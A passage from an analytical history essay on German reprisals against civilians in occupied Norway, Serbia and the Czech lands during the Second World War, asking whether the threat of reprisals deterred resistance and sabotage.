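On 18 August the High Command extended the decree to civilians who endangered the occupiers in other ways, and ordered military courts to suspend the cases they were already hearing. A letter from Lehmann (1944), the head of its legal department, in *Instructions to the German Armistice Commission*, confirms that this included acts "of a political nature". At first the rules spared prisoners already serving sentences, but in September the High Command and the ministries agreed to hand over most of them too. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, put the number of civilians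 in custody at about 24,000 and demanded them as quickly as possible. According to a note of the meeting quoted by Gruchmann, nobody answered the question of why this had suddenly become necessary.

### From Norway to the Soviet Union

These orders let commanders choose from a wide range of punishments. They could shoot hostages, burn villages, deport suspects or whole communities, and impose fines, which the Hague Regulations had tried to restrict. They could also arrest or kill relatives. In July 1944 the Security Police commander at Radom, in central Poland, ordered punishment for the families of resisters as well, and the Nuremberg judgment (PHDN) cites his order as an example of a wider practice.

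The mixture varied greatly between territories. The table gives a figure for each of five territories, but the figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the territories.

| Territory | Main instruments | An indication of scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Arrests, secret deportation, some executions, the destruction of Telavåg | 158 seamen sentenced in Kiel, probably under Night and Fog | Gruchmann |
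| France | Hostage shootings, secret deportation, massacres in 1944 | Nearly 5,000 Night and Fog arrests | United States Holocaust Memorial Museum |
| Serbia | Mass shootings of hostages, above all Jews and Communists | An official guideline of 50 to 100 executions for each German soldier killed | Nuremberg Trials Project |
| Poland | Killing of the elite, hostage shootings, punishment of relatives | 60,000 killed by spring 1940 | EHNE |
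| Occupied Soviet Union | Shooting without trial, burning of villages, deportation for labour | Half a million killed by the end of 1941, in massacres notably of Jews | EHNE |

In France the Germans relied heavily on the French police, who handed over many suspects until the autumn of 1943. Alongside this more selective system, the Germans also shot hostages, as at Nantes in October 1941. From late 1943 they moved units west to prepare for an Allied landing and began to use methods they had used in the east. They mounted large operations against the resistance on the Glières plateau and in the Vercors, and in June 1944 carried out massacres at Tulle and Oradour-sur-Glane.

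Norway saw less of this, but Norwegians feared reprisals even before the orders of 1941. After a British intelligence agent blew up the Lysaker bridge during the 1940 campaign, a group of prominent Norwegians published a warning to saboteurs not to endanger civilians. Porter (2022) describes this episode in *Resistance*, a review of Halik Kochanski's history of the same name, and says German policy ranged from relative restraint in Denmark to open brutality in Russia.

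In the occupied Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, the partisans became much more dangerous in 1942 and 1943, and the Germans responded with large encirclement operations. They surrounded a region, searched it, and then shot the inhabitants or deported them to work in German industry. In one of these operations, Hannover, 40,000 Axis troops inflicted about 10,500 Soviet casualties.

Porter suggests that a more brutal regime gave people a greater incentive to retaliate. Comparing countries cannot show this, because the eastern territories also had forests, large numbers of stranded soldiers and, in time, a Soviet headquarters that supplied the partisans. Comparisons of burned and unburned districts have the same problem.

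### Deterrence or extermination?

Historians disagree about how far the Germans intended these killings to deter. On one reading, German policy was a sincere attempt at deterrence that failed. Keitel and Hitler used the language of deterrence in secret documents, where they had no need to impress the public. Army lawyers argued at length about which procedure would frighten people most. In October 1943 they told commanders in the west that they could hold a local trial after all if that would deter better than a disappearance, and that only the political result mattered. The practice also had a long history outside Nazism. The historian A. Dirk Moses sees German security warfare as an extreme version of the colonial practice of punishing whole communities in advance to forestall resistance.

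On the other reading, reprisals, especially in the east, were a cover for extermination and plunder. The timing supports this. Keitel signed the Barbarossa decree before there were any Soviet partisans behind German lines. The Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that followed the army, then classed Jews as partisans and killed them on a huge scale when the real partisans were weak. Porter notes that by the end of January 1942 the partisans around Orel, south-west of Moscow, had killed only 33 Germans, along with more than 200 Soviet civilians and officials. Plunder is a motive too, because an army that burns a village and sends its people to German factories gains labour even if sabotage continues as before.

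The Germans sometimes killed bystanders even when they knew who was responsible. In the spring of 1942 British raiding parties destroyed 25 aircraft on Crete. The Germans captured four of the raiders, so they knew that Allied soldiers had done it, but they still shot 50 Cretan hostages, according to Air Mail's *Resistance*, another review of Kochanski's book. They may have wanted to punish Cretans for sheltering the raiders, or simply to punish someone.

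EHNE combines the two readings, describing a military tradition to which the Nazis added their ideology. This seems right, since neither reading fits every case, though ideology seems to have counted for far more in the east. In Serbia, the same shootings had both motives. The 1941 uprising seriously threatened German troops and supply lines. The Germans responded by shooting Jewish men they already held, along with Communists, and by the end of the autumn they had shot the country's Jewish men as a group.

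The dispute affects how much we can learn about deterrence from the German record. The historian Alex J. Kay estimates that German anti-partisan warfare killed around a million civilians, not counting actual partisans. Many of the victims would have died whatever the partisans did, so their deaths did not test a threat to kill civilians only if partisans attacked. The growth of the partisan movements during these killings is therefore weaker evidence that terror does not deter than it first appears.

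Villagers had to judge the Germans by their actions, so motive does not entirely settle the question. The best cases for judging deterrence are those in which the Germans announced a threat, carried it out after a particular attack and mostly spared places where there had been no attacks. Some hostage shootings in France and some village burnings in Greece fit this pattern fairly closely. The Einsatzgruppen massacres of 1941 do not, so including them in a count of reprisals will make deterrence look less effective than it was.

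## What happened at Telavåg, and did reprisals restrain sabotage in Norway?

Norway is a good place to look for a deterrent effect. The Germans killed far fewer civilians there than in eastern Europe, so most non-Jewish Norwegians who stayed out of the resistance could expect to be left alone. The resistance organisation Milorg carried out almost no sabotage before 1944, partly because it feared reprisals. The worst reprisal against a Norwegian community, the destruction of the coastal village of Telavåg in 1942, is a less useful test because sabotage did not provoke it.

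### The boats to Britain

Telavåg lies west of Bergen, on the North Sea. Norwegians began crossing to Britain in small boats as soon as the occupation started. More than 30 boats left in May 1940 alone, and over 3,000 people crossed during the war in just under 300 civilian vessels, according to *Tælavåg*, on the local history site Kringom. The early organisers had little or no experience. Boats also brought agents and weapons from Britain.

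One of these boats was the fishing vessel *Olaf*. Popular Historia's *Tragedin i Televag* (2026) describes how it landed weapons and Tor Guldbrandsen at Telavåg. Guldbrandsen belonged to the Linge company, a unit of Norwegians trained by SOE in Britain, and was on his way to set up resistance cells in eastern Norway. Two local men who had already organised several crossings, Josef Øvretveit and Laurits Telle, helped hide the weapons and get him away.

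The *Olaf* returned at dusk on 19 April 1942 with ten tons of weapons, ammunition, food, radio transmitters and tobacco. Telle and his son Lars helped hide the cargo. Two more Linge men, Arne Værum and Emil Hvaal, came ashore and waited in the village for the signal to move on.

Many people in Telavåg knew about the traffic. *Telavåg* describes interviews that the psychologist Magne Raundalen held in 2002 with six people who were six to ten years old at the time. Even as children, they had known that people escaped from the village to England and that some houses had illegal radios. The Gestapo was also watching the village, with help from Norwegian Nazis.

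### The raid and the punishment

At dawn on 26 April a motorboat brought six Gestapo men and three Norwegian state policemen to Telavåg. Two officers of the German Security Police in Bergen, Gerhard Behrens and Henry Bertram, rushed up to the loft of Laurits Telle's house and surprised Værum and Hvaal, who reached for their weapons. Both officers and Værum died in the shooting. The Germans captured Hvaal, who was badly wounded, and then found crates of ammunition, radio equipment and food from England.

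Josef Terboven, the Reichskommissar for Norway, decided to make an example of the village and came on 30 April to supervise. The Germans arrested the men aged 16 to 60 that day and everyone else the next day, according to the North Sea Traffic Museum's *The Telavåg Exhibition*. They blew up and burned all the houses, sank the boats and took away the animals. Kringom dates the demolition of every house to 30 April, while the museum dates it to May, so the work probably started on 30 April and continued into May. One survivor, who was eight at the time, remembered Terboven saying that he would have all the soil removed so that nobody could live there again.

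The Germans sent 72 men to the Sachsenhausen concentration camp in Germany, where 31 of them died. They held the women, children and old people at a school in Bergen until August, and then for about two years at Framnes in Hardanger. At the school they separated children over six from their mothers, intending to send the older ones to children's homes and to work in Germany. Outbreaks of scarlet fever and diphtheria stopped this plan.

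On the day of the two officers' funeral, the Germans also shot 18 young men at Trandum, an execution site near Oslo. The men had no connection with Telavåg and were already under arrest for trying to escape to England. In October 1943 the Germans shot Hvaal at Trandum too, along with Laurits Telle's son.

Other accounts differ on some of this. Military Wiki states that the Germans executed or deported every man in the village, and that they executed Hvaal and "his son", apparently confusing the Hvaal and Telle families. *Deported to Germany* (1942), a report from Stockholm in the Nelson Evening Mail, put the number of deported men at 120. Raundalen and Kringom, who disagree only on minor matters such as Behrens's first name, both give 72 deported and 31 dead, and these are the figures to use.

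The Germans punished the village for the deaths of two policemen and for sheltering agents and weapons. The Linge men belonged to a unit that carried out sabotage, but nobody had attacked a railway, power station or factory at Telavåg. At most, the destruction might show whether reprisals made other coastal villages less willing to help agents.

### What the destruction achieved

Kringom treats Telavåg as the end of an era, after which military units and organisations took over from the amateurs. The reprisal may have contributed to this change, but it had begun earlier. In the autumn of 1941 the Gestapo broke up resistance groups in Bergen and Ålesund. The crossings became steadily more dangerous, and more and more of the passengers were already on the run. The amateurs had also contributed to the change, because their boats carried the men and equipment from which the professional units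 grew.

The boat traffic did not end. Bremnes, on the island of Bømlo further south, was another important centre, and the Germans did not break up its organisation until late. Measuring the effect of Telavåg would require knowing how many boats crossed in the months before and after it, and from which harbours. If the main result was that trained crews from Shetland replaced local fishermen, the threat of reprisals had weakened, because those crews had no families in the harbours they used.

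Terboven's reprisals left it unclear who was safe. The Germans had destroyed a village that sheltered agents, which gave other villages a fairly clear incentive to refuse them. But the 18 men at Trandum had only tried to leave the country, and the Germans killed them for a gunfight they could not have known about. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that if the Norwegians could not learn to love the Germans, they should at least fear them.

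The villagers returned to ruins in the spring of 1945 and rebuilt Telavåg over the next few years with public money and donations. The survivors Raundalen interviewed had never regained the sense of safety they had before the raid. Shortly before the interviews, one had dreamed that the Germans had caught her again. The group thought that having someone to talk to would have helped a great deal.

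### From small fines to the Trondheim emergency

German punishments for actual sabotage in Norway were at first very mild. In the first year of the occupation, resisters in Stavanger cut German telephone cables, and the Germans fined the town. One resident, the journalist Halvor Sivertsen, paid three kroner as his share. *Paying for Sabotage* (2005), a post on the history blog Muninn, reproduces his receipt. By September 1941 the police were ordering residents to guard the cables in three-hour shifts, and anyone who stayed away had to answer to the German Security Police.

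That same month Terboven used executions to break a strike in Oslo, where between 20,000 and 25,000 workers had stopped work after a dispute over milk rations. He declared a state of emergency, and the Germans shot two trade unionists, Viggo Hansteen and Rolf Wickstrøm, and arrested more than 200 people. Pryser's *Arbeiderbevegelsen i motstandskampen* (1994), a history of the Norwegian labour movement's part in the resistance, treats this as the point at which the movement finally went underground. The arrests also made its illegal work harder, because it had lost many of its leaders.

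The Germans also took hostages. After sabotage in the Trøndelag region in March 1942, they arrested Haakon Emil Hoem, the conductor of the Trondheim Symphony Orchestra. Music and Resistance's *Haakon Emil Hoem* records that they sent him to the Falstad concentration camp and released him seven weeks later.

Seven months after Hoem's arrest, hostages in the region had much less chance of surviving. Saboteurs had struck at Glomfjord and Malm, and in early September resisters had shot two German policemen at Majavatn, further north. On 6 October 1942 Terboven declared a state of emergency in Trondheim and the surrounding area, with a curfew from eight in the evening and bans on gatherings and long-distance travel. In a speech in the main square he promised to seize the important people who "pull the strings".

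That evening a loudspeaker in the square announced that the Germans had executed ten prominent residents as "atonement sacrifices". They included a newspaper editor, a theatre director, a bank president and a shipowner. Eight of the ten were still alive at the Gestapo headquarters a block away, where they heard the announcement. The Germans then drove them to Falstad and shot them.

Over the next three days a special court condemned another 24 men, most of them from around Majavatn, where the Germans were breaking up groups that had received British weapons. All were shot, bringing the total to 34. The authorities also used the emergency to arrest the area's Jewish men. They lifted the emergency on 12 October, declaring that order had returned.

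The Trondheim emergency combined selective and indiscriminate violence. The court condemned people whom the Germans suspected of helping the resistance, although its proceedings were summary. The Germans killed the ten hostages because of their standing in the city. Terboven seems to have believed that prominent people either directed the resistance or could stop it if they were frightened enough. As at Ascq, any fall in attacks afterwards could have come from the arrests as easily as from fear.

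### Why Milorg held back

Prominent Norwegians opposed sabotage well before the harsher reprisals of 1941 and 1942. After the attack on the Lysaker bridge, Bishop Eivind Berggrav, the Supreme Court judge Paal Berg and a county governor went on the radio on 14 April 1940, five days after the German invasion, to deplore the sabotage and call for an end to violent resistance. Kochanski, whom Porter quotes, found this response surprising. The Germans already controlled the station, so the speakers were not entirely free, but the broadcast suggests that fear for civilians preceded those reprisals.

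Milorg's leaders had similar worries, and in 1943 they rejected active attacks on the Germans because they expected reprisals out of proportion to anything the attacks could gain. They gave this reason at the time, which is good evidence that the threat of reprisals affected their decision. But they had several other reasons to wait, so they might not have ordered sabotage even without the threat.

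The most important factor was Milorg's purpose. Its leaders were building a force to support an Allied invasion of Norway, which never came because the German troops there surrendered without a fight in May 1945. According to Pryser, the resistance leadership disliked Communist sabotage because it might bring reprisals and might expose Milorg's preparations. An organisation with hidden weapons and a list of future soldiers has good reason to avoid provoking police searches, even without the threat of reprisals against civilians.

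Norway also probably had more German soldiers per inhabitant than any other occupied country, according to Science Norway's *What's the truth about the Communist resistance in Norway*, a report of a debate among historians. Economic sabotage was also awkward for labour leaders, because at least 150,000 Norwegians were working voluntarily on German projects or in firms important to the war in 1943, many for good wages after the unemployment of the 1930s. In January 1945 the writer Helge Krog bitterly attacked the businessmen in the resistance leadership, arguing that they had held back economic resistance to protect their own interests. Krog was not a neutral critic, as he was writing under a pseudonym in a Communist newspaper.

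Milorg's restraint was also less complete than its policy suggested. In May 1943 its leaders met officials of the exiled government's Defence Ministry in Sweden. WWII Norge's *May 1943* records that Milorg set up an organisation for "passive" sabotage in industry the same month. Its members were to do quiet damage in firms working for the Germans, which was presumably less likely to bring reprisals than an explosion. Milorg also paid a Communist group to do some work for it. The historian Terje Halvorsen counts one act of sabotage by this group for Milorg in 1943, and describes it as Milorg's only one before 1944.

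SOE was unhappy with Milorg's caution. During 1942 it wanted sabotage and raids, while Milorg preferred activities that would not lead to reprisals, such as gathering intelligence, according to the History Learning Site. That autumn SOE parachuted in four agents without Milorg's approval to train Milorg members to assassinate informers and Norwegian Nazis, according to Spotter Up's *The Norwegian Milorg*. The two sides compromised at the end of the year, but their quarrel continued.

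In March 1944 SOE officers wrote that they could not understand why Norway, which was exporting a great deal to Germany, should escape the sabotage that Britain was asking for in France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark. In a report, SOE's Stockholm office complained that the exiled government's broadcasts encouraged "soft passivity" and doubted that Milorg had much value as a fighting force. These complaints are evidence that the restraint was real, because SOE wanted sabotage and was not getting it from Milorg.

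SOE's own attacks are poor evidence for judging the effect of reprisals. Herrington (2004), in *The special operations executive in Norway 1940-1945*, argues that wider Allied strategy was the main influence on SOE's plans in Norway. SOE's Norwegian teams also came from Britain under British command, so Milorg could not stop them by refusing to take part. Teams from outside Norway carried out the country's best-known sabotage of the war, against heavy-water production in Telemark.

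### The groups that carried on

Norwegian Communists did not share Milorg's policy. They stayed passive during the German-Soviet pact and turned to sabotage after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to Pryser, they were the only saboteurs permanently based in Norway until the summer of 1944. The most active group was Osvald, led by Asbjørn Sunde, a veteran of the Spanish Civil War. Its members bombed the waiting rooms of Oslo's two main railway stations in February 1942, when the Germans installed the Norwegian Nazi leader Vidkun Quisling as head of government.

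On 21 August 1942, less than four months after Telavåg, Sunde's group blew up the headquarters of the State Police in Oslo. The civilian resistance leadership condemned "pointless acts of terror", and Johan Nygaardsvold, the prime minister in exile, dissociated himself from "individual actions" in a broadcast from London, according to pdf-arkivet's *Nødvendig innsats*. The group carried on, and in October 1943 it blew up a German troop train at Ryghkollen, west of Oslo. Sunde later claimed that about 70 soldiers had died, though the Germans kept the number secret. The Germans shot five local people in revenge, and Milorg and the exiled government reacted angrily to the attack.

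Estimates of how many actions the group carried out vary widely. pdf-arkivet gives at least 109 by about 200 saboteurs up to the summer of 1944, Pryser gives at least 50, and Sunde's own list has 39. Part of the difference may come from whether the count includes a related group in Bergen, which carried out about 30. The totals are not broken down by year, so they cannot show whether attacks fell for a few months after Telavåg or Trondheim, but they do show that any fall was temporary. The group disbanded in 1944 on orders from Moscow.

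The contrast with Milorg illustrates a *selection effect*. Reprisals tend to stop the resisters who care most about civilian losses, and leave sabotage to those who care less or who think the attack is worth those losses. The Communists may have given bystanders' lives less weight (w in the earlier formula), but they may also have valued the attack more (V), since they believed it helped the Soviet Union at a desperate time. Halvorsen points out that they saw themselves as the responsible ones and thought waiting was cowardly.

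The threat of reprisals could therefore reduce sabotage in Norway, but the saboteurs who remained would be harder to deter. It also divided the resistance, because the moderates blamed the Communists for endangering civilians. This division helped the Germans even where the threat prevented no attacks.

### Sabotage in 1944 and 1945

Milorg changed its policy in 1944. The immediate cause was the authorities' plan to call up young Norwegians through the Labour Service, because the resistance feared that they would end up fighting for Germany on the Eastern Front. On 5 May Milorg tried to destroy the service's records in several places in eastern Norway, mostly without success, according to WWII Norge's *May 1944*. Within days Communists destroyed a railway bridge near Hønefoss, and Linge men the last locomotive of the Orkla mining railway. On 10 May the Germans killed ten Norwegians in reprisal.

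The attacks continued. WWII Norge's *September 1944* lists sabotage that month at the weapons factory at Kongsberg, a transformer station at Minnesund and a newly built submarine-chaser at Horten. The Germans declared a state of emergency at Hønefoss, arrested many people and killed two hostages. Later that year saboteurs in Oslo burned down the warehouses of a Swedish ball-bearing company, destroying stock worth £90,000, according to the Evening Post's *Sabotage in Norway* (1944). At the debate reported by Science Norway, the historian Lars Borgersrud said that sabotage and assassinations peaked in the last winter weeks before the German surrender in May 1945.

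Milorg stopped forbidding sabotage while the Germans were still killing people in response to attacks, so an end to reprisals cannot explain the change. The case for sabotage had grown stronger. The Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, and Germany was clearly losing the war. Milorg's leaders were also under growing political pressure to act. Borgersrud thinks that many members might have gone over to the Communists if the leaders had continued to forbid sabotage. Pryser similarly sees Communist pressure as a main cause of the new policy.

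Fear of reprisals probably prevented some sabotage in 1942 and 1943. Milorg had members all over the country and its ally was pressing it to attack, but its leaders refused, giving reprisals as a reason. How much sabotage this fear prevented is very uncertain. Without the threat, Milorg might have begun sabotage a year or two earlier, or it might still have protected its secret army by waiting for the invasion. The deterrent effect depended heavily on Milorg's leaders expecting to gain little from sabotage. Once they expected to gain more, similar reprisals no longer deterred them.

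### Terboven's proposals and Hitler's answer

The Germans noticed the change. On 2 February 1945 the High Command sent the army in Norway a top-secret summary of a report Terboven had made to Hitler. The text is in Fehlis and Jodl's *Report and proposals on measures to take against attacks and sabotage* (1945), document D-582 at Nuremberg.

Terboven, the official most responsible for reprisals in Norway, divided the saboteurs into resisters living in the country, most of them "bourgeois-national" and a minority Communist, and teams that came from England or Sweden and left without contacting the population. He set the outside teams aside because only the armed forces or the Security Police could deal with them. In doing so, he conceded that threats against civilians were of no use against these teams.

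Terboven thought that the moderate majority had once opposed the Communists' sabotage and assassinations, but that this opposition had steadily weakened over the past year. He blamed this largely on a "lack of effective measures on our part". His aim was to threaten the influential leaders of the moderate camp until they turned against sabotage again, and to drive them and the Communists apart. His main proposals were:

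- Shoot leading anti-German industrialists without trial, and announce that a police investigation had convicted them of instigating or assisting sabotage.
- Send similar men to build fortifications behind the Eastern Front.
- Make citizens guard important sites. If saboteurs struck and the guards themselves could not be caught, send their male relatives to the Eastern Front to work on defences and their female relatives to work in German arms factories.
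- Impose levies on the upper class, confiscate tobacco and alcohol, and offer rewards.
- Use troops against districts with many acts of sabotage or many drops of sabotage equipment.

The choice of industrialists followed the same reasoning as the Trondheim shootings of 1942, when Terboven had promised to seize the people who pulled the strings. Terboven conceded that none of the measures was a cure by itself, but said that together they might stop sabotage from increasing further and "perhaps" reduce it.

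Terboven's claim that moderate Norwegians had opposed sabotage is fairly reliable, because Norwegian historians describe the same quarrel from the other side. His explanation of why their opposition faded is unreliable. He was asking for wider powers, so it suited him to blame German leniency, and he left out the invasion of France, the Labour Service and the approaching German defeat. The Germans had also killed hostages and carried out other reprisals in the same year that he complained of a lack of effective measures.

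Hitler accepted only some of the proposals. He rejected both shooting influential Norwegians without trial and taking hostages to protect against sabotage. No proposal on the list used the word "hostages", so he may have meant the threat to the guards' relatives, which came closest. The summary gives no reason for either refusal, so they can't be treated as an admission that reprisals had failed. Still, Hitler was refusing in Norway what he had demanded across Europe in 1941.

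Reprisals in Norway continued after the refusal. Within a week the resistance killed Karl Marthinsen, the head of the Norwegian State Police. On 9 February a firing squad that included Norwegian policemen shot twenty resisters at Akershus Fortress in Oslo.

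## Where did German reprisals reduce resistance?

Serbia and the Czech lands offer the best evidence that German reprisals reduced resistance. In Serbia, a large uprising collapsed at the end of 1941, after German troops had shot tens of thousands of civilians. In the Czech lands, organised resistance almost ceased after the Germans destroyed the villages of Lidice and Ležáky in June 1942. But in both places the Germans were also attacking the resistance directly during the same weeks, so fear of reprisals was not the only possible cause.

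### The Serbian rising of 1941

The uprising began in July 1941, after Germany sent its best troops in the Balkans to the Soviet front. Tito's Communist-led Partisans, joined later in the summer by Mihailović's Chetniks, blew up bridges, derailed trains, cut telephone lines and raided police posts. Damage around the mines at Bor deprived German industry of nearly a month's supply of copper.

The Germans were shooting civilians before the rising started. In *Measures to Put Down Resistance and to Uphold Law and Order*, Wakabayashi (2010) uses German army files to trace the policy. In April the Germans hanged 18 residents of Pančevo and shot 18 more because a sniper had killed one SS soldier and wounded another. After an ambush in July they rounded up and shot 81 men from nearby villages and fields. By the end of August they had killed about 1,000 people whom they classed as Communists and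 Jews.

The uprising spread anyway. By early October the insurgents held territory around the town of Užice with about a million inhabitants and a working arms factory, according to *From Resistance to Collaboration* (Bešlin, 2024).

In September Hitler put an Austrian general, Franz Böhme, in charge of Serbia and sent him reinforcements. On 10 October Böhme turned Keitel's guideline of 50 to 100 executions into a fixed rule of 100 hostages for each German killed and 50 for each wounded. *Repression*, a study of the army's campaign in Serbia, links unrestricted terror to the shortage of German troops. Revenge was also a motive. DW quotes Böhme telling his largely Austrian units that they could avenge the comrades they had lost in Serbia in 1914.

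The two best-known massacres followed within days. At Kraljevo, where insurgents were besieging the German garrison, soldiers locked up the town's men in a rolling-stock factory and shot them in groups of 100. The division recorded 1,755 dead, and later estimates are about 2,000. At Kragujevac the Germans were avenging ten dead and 26 wounded, for which Böhme's rule required 2,300 executions. They shot about 2,780 people, including 144 secondary-school pupils.

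### How the army filled its quotas

The fighting that led to the Kragujevac massacre had taken place around Gornji Milanovac, nearly 40 kilometres away. According to a German report, nobody had attacked soldiers in Kragujevac itself, and the army took hostages there because it could not find enough elsewhere. Staying quiet had therefore not protected the townspeople.

The historian Christopher Browning has shown that the army filled its quotas for many of the other shootings with Jewish men from the camps. Harald Turner, the head of the German military administration, wrote in a private letter of 17 October, quoted by Holocaust Controversies (2011), that he had had 2,000 Jews and 200 Roma shot in eight days and that another 2,200 people, nearly all Jews, would be shot. After attacks near Valjevo, Böhme's command ordered the shooting of 2,200 Serbs, but the reported victims were about 600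 Jews and Roma. semlin.info's *Holocaust in Serbia* explains that the army shot other Serbian civilians mainly where it ran short of Jews and jailed Communists, or where it was punishing villages it suspected of sheltering Partisans.

Killing Jewish prisoners could hardly deter the insurgents by making them fear for their own neighbours. The prisoners had no influence over the Partisans and could not save themselves by obeying. A Serbian villager might even have concluded that the Germans would respond to the next attack by killing prisoners instead of villagers, at least while there were prisoners left in the camps.

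The army also carried unfilled execution quotas forward. *Anti-partisan warfare and reprisals in WWII Yugoslavia* (Thompson, 2004) reproduces a report in which the 342nd Infantry Division listed one dead and five wounded for the first half of November, which called for 350 executions. The division subtracted 73 enemies killed in action and 129 people it had already shot, leaving 148. It then added 3,250 from earlier periods, for a total of 3,398. People could therefore be shot in a quiet week to fill an old quota, which made it harder to see how good behaviour would protect them.

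Working for Germany did not always protect Serbs from reprisals. At Kraljevo, the German army shot the whole Serbian workforce of an aircraft factory that supplied it, along with 40 members of a Serbian unit fighting on the German side. But active political loyalty could save a man's life when staying out of trouble did not. At Kragujevac, Serbian fascists got more than 3,000 prisoners removed from the execution lists as "genuine nationalists".

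### What ended the rising?

The shootings had not stopped the rising by October, when Bešlin says it peaked. It collapsed after the Germans brought in more troops. The 342nd Infantry Division arrived from France in late September, and another full division came from Germany in November. They swept through north-western Serbia and then attacked Užice, which fell at the end of November. By mid-December the Germans had inflicted over 2,000 casualties on the insurgents.

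These operations were extremely brutal towards civilians, but some of their measures did not depend on fear. The army ordered the internment of all males aged 14 to 70 at Šabac and all men aged 15 to 60 between the Sava and Drina rivers. It also burned villages that had housed and fed insurgents. Interned men could not join the Partisans even if they did not fear reprisals, and the burned villages could no longer supply the insurgents with food.

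The split between the two resistance movements weakened the rising further. On 31 October Mihailović ordered an attack on the Partisans, and the next day fighting broke out across the free territory. The Partisans soon gained the advantage, but they now had to fight the Chetniks as well as the Germans, and the two movements' joint attacks on German garrisons ended.

The offensive and the split are probably enough to explain the fall of Užice. The shootings may have helped by frightening villagers away from the insurgents, but Kalyvas quotes Browning's finding that German observers thought the policy was driving peaceful and politically indifferent Serbs to the Partisans. A senior German officer also reported that the insurgents, who had treated their prisoners humanely, now usually abused and shot them.

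The surviving Partisans withdrew through the Sandžak to Bosnia, where the Germans launched a new operation in January 1942 against an estimated 4,000 guerrillas. Counting only the attacks in Serbia would therefore exaggerate what the Germans had achieved.

### Why Mihailović waited and Tito did not

Mihailović wanted to build an underground force and save it for an Allied landing. He remembered the mass execution of Serbian hostages in the First World War and did not want a premature rising to cause another. The October massacres seem to have strengthened this view. Bill Hudson, an SOE officer who reached his headquarters a few days later, recalled that the wailing of women in the fields at sunrise and sunset had a very strong effect on Mihailović.

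Bešlin is much less sympathetic, arguing that Mihailović's main concern was to destroy the Communists. The dates support part of this account. A German document of 17 July mentions contact with a representative of Mihailović's movement, and in early September his delegates negotiated with Milan Nedić, the head of the collaborationist government. On 19 September Mihailović told Tito that the rising was premature. He therefore already favoured waiting before the massacres at Kraljevo and Kragujevac, though not before German reprisals began.

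On 11 November Mihailović met German officers at the village of Divci and asked for ammunition to fight the Partisans. He said he had attacked German garrisons only to keep up with the Communists: "They went to Čačak, so I had to too." He was trying to win the Germans over, so he had reason to play down his attacks. But his explanation is plausible, because a resistance leader who waits while a rival fights may lose followers to him. The competition had pushed Mihailović into attacks he thought unwise.

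The Germans had already read out a statement rejecting Mihailović's offer. They did not trust him because he had been attacking them while he negotiated, and they demanded his unconditional surrender. The shootings may have helped persuade him to negotiate, but the Germans would not give him any assurance in return for holding back.

Tito's Partisans wanted a social revolution as well as liberation, and believed in fighting the occupier constantly. They were also less exposed to reprisals than the Chetniks. Many Chetniks were local men who took up arms when called and then went home, so their own families were in danger. The Partisans relied more on mobile units that could leave a district after an attack. Fighting early could also bring them recruits, which was part of the reason they attacked Gornji Milanovac. The Partisan leader Milovan Djilas later wrote that the Kragujevac massacre had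 convinced the Chetniks that the Partisans were provoking the Germans too soon. The massacre therefore gave the Chetniks another reason to turn on the Partisans, which may have helped the Germans more than fear of reprisals did.

### The quiet of 1942

The case that reprisals deterred resistance is stronger for the year after the uprising. In December 1941 Böhme's successor, Paul Bader, praised the reprisals for helping to suppress the uprising quickly and ordered them to continue. By mid-March 1942 German reports described the population as cowed. Wakabayashi finds that Serbia then stayed fairly calm for about six months. From late March to October, German files record reprisal executions on only one occasion, in June.

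According to the same files, Serbs had turned against the Communists, whom they blamed for the previous year's losses, and some even took part in executing them. The files are an occupying army's reports on its own success, but Serbia remained quiet even after Germany had withdrawn two of its divisions by the end of January. This suggests that fear, exhaustion or both had an effect. Wakabayashi concludes that the memory of the massacres intimidated people and partly made up for the shortage of troops.

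The calm also had other causes. Most of the Partisans had left, although Bešlin notes that they kept a sizeable presence in the south. A Bulgarian corps took over south-eastern Serbia and savagely suppressed resistance there. The Germans patrolled constantly to make their forces look larger, and in the summer of 1942 they expanded their network of Serbian informers. They also held thousands of "atonement prisoners", mostly political enemies, and hundreds of hostages from all parts of society, whom they exchanged at intervals.

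The rate of reprisals was lower during this period, because Bader had cut it from 100 executions to 50 for each German killed, and to 25 for each one wounded. These rates had applied since December 1941. Some accounts date the cut to February 1943, but that month's order restated the existing rates. Maintaining the calm therefore did not require 100 executions for each dead German. This does not show that lower quotas worked better, because the rising had already been defeated.

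Reprisals had their clearest effect on sabotage along the railway from Belgrade to Niš, which carried supplies towards the German forces in North Africa. Britain asked Mihailović to attack it in 1942. He mostly held back, and Wakabayashi attributes this to fear of reprisals against civilians. In November his men instead began attacking Serbian mayors and officials who worked for the Germans. The Germans responded by extending reprisals to cover attacks on these officials and damage to installations.

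Reprisal executions became almost daily in 1943. But when Italy surrendered that September and an Allied landing in the Balkans seemed likely, the Chetniks began attacking railways across Serbia. As with Milorg in Norway, reprisals no longer deterred the leaders once they saw more to gain from fighting. Mihailović had also been saving his forces for a landing, so fear of reprisals only partly explains why the Chetniks had waited.

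### The Czech resistance before Lidice

In the Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia, the German name for the Czech lands occupied in March 1939, the resistance was already badly damaged before the reprisals of 1942. Sabotage had increased after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Workers slowed production, and saboteurs cut telephone lines and damaged railway wagons. In September 1941 Hitler sent Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Reich's security police, to take charge in Prague.

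Heydrich declared martial law at once. Over the next two months his courts had about 400 people executed, and the police arrested thousands. The police also broke up much of ÚVOD, the main non-Communist resistance organisation, and seized the transmitter it used to contact London. Heydrich gave armaments workers extra rations. By the spring of 1942 organised sabotage was weak and the factories were working steadily for Germany. Heydrich's violence was mostly selective, and he combined it with rewards for people who cooperated.

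President Edvard Beneš's government in exile wanted a spectacular act to show the Allies that the Czechs were resisting. In December 1941 a British aircraft dropped Jozef Gabčík and Jan Kubiš, two soldiers trained by SOE, to kill Heydrich. Resistance leaders at home were horrified when they worked out the plan. Early in May 1942 they radioed London to ask it to cancel the attack. They argued that killing Heydrich would not help the Allies, would bring unprecedented reprisals and would destroy what was left of their organisation. They suggested targeting a Czech collaborator instead if London needed an assassination for political reasons.

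This plea shows that the threat of reprisals deterred the people who lived under it. But they did not control the operation, and London did not call it off. Gabčík and Kubiš attacked Heydrich's car in Prague on 27 May, and he died on 4 June.

### After the killing of Heydrich

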